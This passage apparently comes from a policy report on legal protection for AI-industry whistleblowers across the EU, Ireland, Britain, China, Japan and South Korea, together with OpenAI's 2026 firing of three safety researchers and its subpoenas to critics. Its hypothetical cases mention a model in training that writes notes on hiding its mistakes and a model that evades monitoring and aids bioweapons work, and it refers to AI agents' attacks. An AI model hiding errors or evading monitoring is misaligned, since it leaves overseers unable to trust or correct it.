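The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 87 of the AI Act. The amendments in the Council of the European Union's final text skip from Article 77 to Article 95. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows Article 87's wording and the Act's general application date unchanged.

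However, the amendments reduced what workers can report for now. They delayed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Companies cannot violate these duties before they apply. An employee might still be able to report that a violation is very likely once the duties apply, but this would be hard to argue a year in advance.

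The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. A company that released a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and no safeguards would probably also be in breach. Fewer dangerous releases are therefore lawful in Europe than in the United States.

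### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel for whistleblowers, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are.

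*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) states that the EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers. The Office should describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AI Whistleblower Initiative [AIWI], 2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, so it is not an independent reviewer, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the promises work in practice.

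People without a professional connection must use a different channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which accepts complaints about infringements but requires the complainant's name and contact details.

For its first eight months, the whistleblower tool protected its users mainly through confidentiality. The Commission warned that until 2 August 2026, legal protection against retaliation would not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches. A worker could be protected before then if her report also concerned a subject listed in the Directive, such as product safety or privacy. AIWI argued that the AI Act was a product safety law and so already came under the Directive, but this argument was untested, and a worker who relied on it would have risked her job.

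The July amendments gave the Office more power to follow up some reports. It now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If it suspects a violation involving such a system, its inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They have no power to enter an office in San Francisco, where much of the evidence may be.

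### What European protection leaves out

Whistleblowers may still lack protection when they report dangers that break no rule, especially before a model's release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An engineer who discovers that a model in training writes notes on how to hide its mistakes may therefore have no breach to report. She could argue that the company was about to release the model and that a breach was very likely. Her argument would be weaker if the company meant to keep the model for its own staff, and Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the law protects reports about risks that arise only from internal use.

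The tool makes this gap easy to overlook. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about AI Act violations or "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", which is broader than what the Directive protects. Someone who reported one of these other activities, and whom the company later identified, might find that the Directive did not protect her job. Article 82 of the AI Act allows a national authority to demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, so it would make sense to protect those who report such systems.

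AIWI says that employees in California can use the tool but won't receive EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch say that a worker outside the EU qualifies for that protection if she has an EU employment contract. Most of the people who train OpenAI's and Anthropic's models work in the United States under American contracts, so most of them can report through the tool and hope to remain anonymous, but they would not have EU protection against retaliation.

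Member states have also implemented the Directive unevenly. In 2024 the Commission reported that several countries' laws needed to cover more subjects and protect better against retaliation. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for implementing the Directive late. Countries may choose whether authorities must accept anonymous reports, and whether to protect reports on subjects beyond EU law.

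Ireland shows how much that last choice can matter. OpenAI, Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if the company has broken no law. An engineer in Dublin could report the unreleased model if she had good evidence that it would probably hurt people, though notes about hiding coding errors might not be enough. The Act voids any contract term that would stop her from reporting it.

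A whistleblower in Ireland might have trouble finding an official who understands a disclosure about AI. Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025 that the country had not yet named a body to receive such disclosures. When there is no obvious recipient, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner can take a report and pass it to a suitable authority.

The Irish Act may also exclude some evaluators' staff. It does not treat a matter as wrongdoing if the worker's employer has the job of detecting it and was not itself involved, and an evaluator's job is to detect problems at developers. A court might read the exception narrowly because the Directive contains nothing like it, but an evaluator in Ireland would need legal advice before assuming that its staff were protected.

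### Britain

Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive. Its whistleblower protection comes from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which amended the Employment Rights Act 1996. This protection covers employees, agency staff and many people who do work personally under a contract, but generally not the genuinely self-employed, volunteers or applicants for jobs outside the health service.

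A worker must make what the Act calls a *qualifying disclosure*. She has to reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of the following:

- a crime
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to anyone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added with effect from April 2026
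- an attempt to conceal any of these

A disclosure about a lawful AI model can qualify for protection if the model endangers health or safety, but not if making the disclosure is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

What else she has to show depends on whom she tells. She doesn't have to show anything more if she tells her employer or gets legal advice. She can also tell a *prescribed person*, a regulator or other official on a list that ministers maintain, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her allegation is substantially true. To tell anyone else, including a journalist, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and it must be reasonable for her to go to that recipient. She normally also needs a further reason, such as having already told her employer, unless the failure is exceptionally serious.

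The UK's list of prescribed persons, as amended up to 2025, included no body responsible for AI models. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive takes reports about risks to the public from people's work. An engineer could argue that a dangerous model is such a risk, but the Executive has little experience of language models. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for any matter that another listed body covers.

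The UK's AI Security Institute was not on the list of bodies prescribed to receive whistleblowers' reports, so an engineer who took her evidence there would have had to satisfy the same kind of conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. Ministers could add the Institute without a new Act of Parliament, because the 1998 whistleblowing law lets them add bodies to the list by order. The Institute depends on developers' cooperation for access, and it might object that they would be less open with it if it also collected complaints about them. A separate office in the same government department could receive the reports instead.

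Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any term of an agreement, including a settlement, that purports to prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement remains in force. A former employee who signed a non-disparagement clause could therefore report a dangerous model to a suitable regulator, but the clause might still bar her from criticising her manager's competence.

UK reform has been slow and has mostly concerned other subjects. The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes a provision that will void many agreements forbidding workers to talk about harassment or discrimination, once ministers bring it into force. In July 2025 the government published research it had commissioned on the whistleblowing framework, but did not commit to a new law. Supporters of more ambitious reform want an independent Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and support people who report.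 Private members' bills to create one had repeatedly failed by the end of 2025.

### China

China has no general law that protects whistleblowers across the private sector. It has many separate rules that invite people to report violations, and some of these rules forbid reprisals.

China's Work Safety Law comes closest to covering a danger that breaks no rule. It lets anyone report a hazard that might cause an accident, and it forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems. But it deals with accidents in production, such as explosions in mines and factories, and applying it to a language model's output would be a stretch. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks, and requires the authorities to keep the reporter's identity confidential. The 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain to regulators about services that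 break the law. Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the generative AI rules expressly forbid employers to dismiss employees who report.

Ordinary employment law gives Chinese whistleblowers some protection. Employers in China, unlike most in America, need a legally recognised reason to dismiss someone, and an unlawfully dismissed worker can demand her job back or twice the usual severance pay. But a serious breach of company rules is a recognised reason, and a company will probably say that a whistleblower who copied training records committed one.

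China's market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per case for reports of major violations, such as unsafe food or products. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations and major hidden risks. This was guidance to officials, so a dismissed engineer could not sue her employer under it.

China's law on state secrets creates a risk that a whistleblower may not be able to judge for herself. The law, which the legislature strengthened in 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest, including some in science, technology and economic development. The secrecy authorities settle disputes about whether something is secret. Supplying state secrets to foreigners generally carries five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Illegally supplying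 commercial secrets to foreigners is a separate offence that carries up to five years, or more in serious cases. An engineer who sent training records to a foreign evaluator or newspaper might therefore commit a crime even if nobody had classified them.

Other countries also punish people who leak classified information, and most protect trade secrets. China's secrecy rules cover more of the material that an AI company might hold, and the country has no general protection for disclosures in the public interest.

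Warning people inside China can also be risky. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat group about patients with a disease that resembled SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. They withdrew it in March 2020, after he had died of Covid-19.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have general whistleblower laws, but both protect reports only about violations of listed statutes.

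Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees, company officers and people who left within the past year. Amendments from 2025, which take effect on 1 December 2026, add freelancers. They also void agreements that forbid protected reports and make it a crime to dismiss or discipline an employee for making one. Managers face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and companies face a fine of up to ¥30 million (about $200,000). The Act offers whistleblowers no reward.

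In Japan, a protected report must concern a crime, or conduct that can lead to certain penalties, under one of roughly 500 laws that protect people's lives, property and other interests. An employee needs little proof to report to her employer. To report to a regulator, she needs either reasonable grounds or a signed written statement explaining why she believes the report is true. To go to the press, she needs reasonable grounds and one further circumstance, such as an imminent danger to life. She also qualifies if she has reasonable grounds and the company did not tell her within 20 days of a written report that it would investigate, compared with three months in the EU.

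Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act would not help an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use, but it contains no penalties, so a company that ignored it would not commit the kind of violation that the Act covers.

South Korea's Protection of Public Interest Reporters Act of 2011 lets anyone, whether or not they work for the company, report violations of more than 450 listed laws on subjects such as health, safety, the environment and consumer protection. People can report to the company, a regulator, the police, a member of the National Assembly or the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which runs the system. Newspapers are not on the list. People who want to hide their names from the authorities can report through a lawyer.

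The South Korean law has the strongest incentives of the three. Insiders can receive a share of the money the state recovers because of their report. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower risks up to three years in prison, and anyone who reveals the whistleblower's identity risks up to five. The Act also voids contract terms that forbid protected reports.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to identify and reduce safety risks. An engineer who reported a failure to do this would need to check that the AI Basic Act was on the list of laws covered by whistleblower protection, or point to another law that was.

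### One lawful model in six systems

The table shows how each system would treat the safety researcher from the earlier example if she went to a government body or to a newspaper. Her company has broken no law, but it has a model that evades monitoring and can help with biological weapons. This time the model is unreleased, she works under a local contract, and her evidence is good. The first row shows the minimum the Directive requires, which applies where a country has added nothing to it.

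| System | Tells a government body | Tells a newspaper | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | Probably not protected, unless a breach was very likely | Probably not protected | No breach of EU law to report |
| Ireland | Protected if she reasonably believes that people are likely to be endangered | Protected if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if officials failed to act | Showing that harm is likely |
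| Britain | Protected if the danger falls within a listed body's remit, otherwise only on stricter conditions | Possibly protected if the danger is exceptionally serious and going to the press was reasonable | No listed body for AI models as of 2025 |
| China | No clear protection beyond ordinary dismissal law | Not protected, and possibly a crime if the newspaper is foreign | No general whistleblower law, broad secrecy offences |
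| Japan | Not protected | Not protected | No violation of a listed law |
| South Korea | Not protected | Not protected | No violation of a listed law, and newspapers are not a permitted recipient |

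## Retaliation: how it happens, how it is proved and whether rewards help

A worker whose warning is protected by law still has to show that her employer punished her for it. Employers rarely admit to that motive, and an employee who raises concerns may also have broken a company rule. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is the best-known recent dispute of this kind, and outsiders still can't tell who is right.

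### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. At OpenAI, Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager and, according to the letter the three later published, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up.

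*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject. METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on the encrypted app Signal.

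On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

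In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Both men say the company also cited the disappearing messages. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained.

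All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes their claim that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. According to the blog thezvi, they also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

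OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

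OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is common among employers, partly because a detailed accusation can lead to a defamation suit or reveal the secret the company wants to protect. Without those details, though, the public cannot check either account.

The known facts fit both accounts. OpenAI had a suspected leak to investigate, and employees who let their chats with a suspect disappear destroy evidence that might have cleared them. Companies that face lawsuits or official inquiries must also preserve relevant records. But talking to METR was Korbak's job, and he says Silicon Valley treats disappearing messages as basic security. Balesni himself has considered an innocent explanation, and part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation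 mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

An investigation into contacts with outside safety researchers will mostly catch employees whose work involves such contacts, so it can discourage that work even if nobody intends it to. Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who say they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. That evidence is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so publicly.

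The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it among the assessors announced in November. But the programme limits private conversations with assessors, which does little to reassure nervous engineers.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer. Members of the minority party can't compel a company to reply, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

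*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over its agents' attacks. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to a Russian news report, Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI or settled with it by the end of November. California generally allows three years for a whistleblower claim, so the lack of a suit is weak evidence about the strength of their case.

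OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his account that he had previously received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said at the time that his concerns had not led to his departure.

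A similar dispute concerns the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 after she objected to a product launch. The public has not seen the evidence that would resolve any of these disputes.

### What a worker has to prove

In American retaliation cases, the worker must usually show that she made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected she had made it, that the employer then took action against her, and that the disclosure caused the action.

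Under many American laws, an employer's action short of dismissal can count as retaliation if it might have deterred a reasonable worker from reporting. A demotion would normally count. Taking away a safety researcher's access to training transcripts might too, because it could end her useful work even if her salary stayed the same.

Workers who report anonymously can have trouble proving retaliation. A manager who didn't know that an employee was the source can hardly have fired her for reporting, and if he guessed, she has to prove that he did. Reporting openly makes retaliation easier to prove, but it also makes it easier for an employer to retaliate.

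Korbak and Balesni might be unable to prove the first element, a protected disclosure. California's whistleblower laws don't cover conversations with METR or Greenblatt. The concerns they raised with managers could qualify, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that these revealed a violation of law or a catastrophic danger. No statute requires a company to keep its models' reasoning readable, although a developer that promised this in its published safety framework would have to keep that promise. OpenAI could therefore win a lawsuit even if it fired them for the reasons they suspect.

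### A mixed motive under three tests

The law has different ways of handling an employer that fires someone for both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one. Suppose an engineer tells California's attorney general that her company skipped a safety review its framework requires. A month later, a security check finds that she had sent a confidential test file to her personal email account, which company rules forbid. The file had nothing to do with her report. Her manager writes to a colleague, "She went behind our backs, and now this", and fires her. The company had previously caught five other employees doing the same thing, and had fired three and warned two.

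Under the *but-for* test, she must prove that she would probably have kept her job if she had not made the report, though the report need not be the only cause. Since the company fired three of the five others, a court might well conclude that she would probably have lost her job anyway. The federal law that protects ordinary workplace safety complaints uses this test.

Under the *contributing factor* test, she only has to prove that her report played some part in the decision, and the manager's message proves that. The company must then show by *clear and convincing evidence*, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have fired her anyway. Its record of warning two of the five makes that very difficult. California's whistleblower laws and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act use this test, and the federal AI whistleblower bill would adopt it. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024),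 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Murray later lost his jury verdict again on another ground.

The EU Whistleblower Directive reverses the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had properly justified grounds. The Directive's preamble adds that the employer's action must be "not linked in any way" to the report. If the engineer worked in Dublin and had reported a breach of the AI Act, she would not need the manager's message to establish this presumption, and with the message she would almost certainly win.

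| Test | She must prove | The company must prove | If it had fired three of the five others | If it had fired all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Her report made the difference | Nothing, though it will give its own reason | She probably loses | She almost certainly loses |
| Contributing factor | Her report played some part | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway | She probably wins | She probably loses |
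| EU reversed burden | She reported and then suffered harm | It had justified grounds, unconnected with her report | She almost certainly wins | Uncertain, because the message links the dismissal to her report |

Employers object that if they bear the burden of proof, an employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to make dismissal harder. The rule does make this more tempting, but she would still need reasonable grounds for the report, and a company that had already documented its complaints about her work could use those records in its defence. The employer also holds most of the evidence about its own reasons. At OpenAI, for example, only the company knows everything its investigation found, so it makes sense to require the company to produce that evidence.

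### How often whistleblowers suffer

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company itself, employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC, the financial regulator, 7 per cent. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties. The 82 per cent figure covers a few dozen people at most, all of whom had exposed a major fraud, and relies on their own allegations.

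Surveys of ordinary workers have produced very different rates of retaliation. In 2013 the Ethics Resource Center surveyed more than 6,000 American employees, and 21 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. Its successor organisation put the American figure at 79 per cent in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have risen nearly fourfold in seven years, so changes in the survey probably explain part of the difference. Retaliation seems to be common and to get worse as the stakes rise, but nobody has a reliable rate for AI companies.

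The best evidence that fear keeps people quiet comes from workplace safety. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) relies on American states having raised their unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, and the paper found that they led employees to make more safety complaints to the regulator. This design is much stronger than asking people whether they feel afraid. The study probably understates what an AI engineer risks, because unemployment benefits replace very little of her pay.

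### Thirty well-known cases

To learn what a whistleblower office for AI should offer, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied 30 past cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (March 2026). They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 facts about each, mostly from interviews and newspaper reports. Where a fact was unknown in some cases, they gave a range by counting those cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

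Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. They unjustly dismissed the whistleblower in 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually told someone outside it.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. At least 87 per cent of the 30 seemed to have a moral motive, and a third also held a grudge. Money motivated about a quarter of them, although only four had used an official procedure that could have paid them.

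Beri and Baker acknowledge their study's limits. Their lists include only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, so the study cannot show how these whistleblowers differ from people who stayed silent or whom officials ignored. Their fame probably explains much of the low figure for anonymity, and it may inflate the figure for retaliation because a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction. Even in a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, the retaliation figure would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Almost half of the cases come from government, including a fifth from intelligence agencies, whose staff face different risks from software engineers.

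Case studies are more useful for showing how things go wrong, and Beri and Baker base several of their proposals on what went wrong in theirs. Many of the whistleblowers seemed too distressed to judge their options well, so they suggest that an AI whistleblower office could include an advice body to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report. In California this would help engineers who are unsure whether a danger meets the threshold in SB 53. But the advice would need legal force, because otherwise an engineer might rely on it and a court might then disagree with it.

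The paper also recommends anonymous reporting through a lawyer or a secure website, witness protection for people threatened with violence, and special visas for foreign informants. An engineer already working in the United States on an H-1B visa may need different help, because if she is dismissed, she normally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country.

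### Paying whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act gives a similar share to people who expose fraud against the US government. Beri and Baker recommend a larger percentage for AI whistleblowers, unless the fines are very high, because they may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers.

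Dyck and colleagues found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. The US government pays for much of American healthcare, so people who report fraud there can often claim a reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, though healthcare may differ from other industries in other ways. They found no sign that these incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits.

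Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, used lawsuits under the False Claims Act to test whether rewards attract weak claims. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra suits were not mostly weak.

Weak claims still take time to review. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees handle the tips, which would mean about 500 or more each per year. AI tips could be harder to assess, since someone might have to run tests on the model. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as the office rarely punishes a company because of one. This holds for the company's incentives, but an office overloaded with bad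 tips could reach a good one too late.

Companies also worry that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when a manager could often fix the problem faster. The SEC's rules try to prevent this by treating an employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as if she had reported to the SEC on the day she reported internally. Using the internal channel can also increase her reward. The SEC has reported that about 80 per cent of the employees it rewarded had first raised the problem internally or knew that their managers were aware of it. When Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, 18 of the 22 insiders said they had first tried to fix the problem internally. Both figures come from people whose cases succeeded, but they suggest that most employees see a reward as compensation for the trouble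 that follows rather than a reason to bypass their managers.

A reward that grows with the penalty could also tempt someone to delay reporting while the violation gets worse. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay. Such delays would matter more for AI, where a dangerous model could already be in use after a few months.

The biggest problem with paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty is that an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model would get nothing. Even where a company has broken the law, the sums may be small. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a share of 10 to 30 per cent would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. By comparison, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, and a tenth of a €15 million fine would be €1.5 million, but the Act offers no reward.

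Rewards would therefore probably bring in more reports of export control violations or fraud against investors, but very few more warnings about models that break no rule. An AI whistleblower office could pay for useful information from its own budget, whether or not the information led to a fine. It would then have to judge how useful each warning was, which is difficult when the predicted disaster never happens.

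### Who pays for the lawyer

A worker usually needs a lawyer before she reports, to check who may receive her evidence and which documents she can safely take. In the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and many federal whistleblower laws make the employer pay the worker's fees if she wins, but a win may take years. Some lawyers charge nothing at first and take a share of any award, often about a third. This arrangement suits a well-paid engineer who has lost valuable shares, because her claim may be large.

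Contingency fees work badly for someone whom the company is suing. If she successfully defends a claim that she breached her NDA, there may be no money for the lawyer to take a share of, so she usually has to pay by the hour or find a lawyer who will work for free. The same problem arises when someone wants advice before reporting, because she may decide not to report and never have a claim.

European courts often make the losing side pay the winner's costs, which adds to the worker's risk. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires governments to ensure whistleblowers can get free, independent information and advice, and to offer legal aid in some cases. Governments can also choose to provide money and psychological support. Psychological support matters because half of the 26 people in Kesselheim and colleagues' study reported stress-related health problems.

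Charities provide some of the missing support. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, represented Frances Haugen when she disclosed internal documents from Facebook. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers with legal, practical and psychological problems. In Britain, Protect runs a free advice line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets employees of AI companies ask outside experts questions without disclosing confidential information. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, gave free legal representation to some of the former OpenAI employees behind the 2024 letter.

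These groups are small compared with the companies' legal departments, and most rely on donations, so they have to choose their cases. They can pay for advice much more easily than replace a salary. A public fund could instead pay a dismissed worker part of her wages until a court first ruled on whether she should get her job back. Taxpayers would lose some money on claims that failed, though the state could recover the rest from employers who lost. The fund would also help workers whose warnings never led to a fine, as long as the law protected their reports.

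## Lawsuits, subpoenas and visa bans against outside critics

AI companies cannot fire their outside critics, and usually no law forbids the critics' work, but companies and governments can still make it difficult. The subpoenas OpenAI served in 2025 and the political attacks on METR in 2026 directly concern AI safety. The lawsuits X brought against research groups and the US visa bans of December 2025 arose from work on social media, but AI companies and governments could use the same legal tools against AI researchers.

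### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A subpoena is a formal order to hand over documents or to testify. In an American federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can send one to an outsider without asking a judge first. Even an outsider who has done nothing wrong can receive one if they have something that might be relevant to the case.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, accusing him of damaging it through a campaign of attacks that included a fake takeover bid. A judge let the counterclaims proceed in August (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was behind its other critics.

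OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, when and how much they gave, and asked for every document it had about OpenAI's governance. Those documents included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so a subpoena to a watchdog can expose whistleblowers who confided in it.

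OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a three-person group that had worked on California's SB 53, while the bill was still under debate. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Several were about Musk, and the seventh was for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time. Calvin says OpenAI was demanding his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

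Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas publicly. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He said the deputy was working for a company that delivers legal papers and had phoned Calvin beforehand. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to align the bill with other standards.

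The questions about Musk's money were reasonable, given the counterclaims. The request about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because most of what it covered had nothing to do with Musk. Kwon's point about the brief also doesn't explain the other subpoenas. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned alongside several of the groups, noted that three of the groups had filed no brief in the case. All three, however, had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon replied that The Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to it. By that reasoning, a company could demand the donor list of anyone who agreed with its opponent.

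This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but thought aggressive lawyers with too little supervision might explain it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

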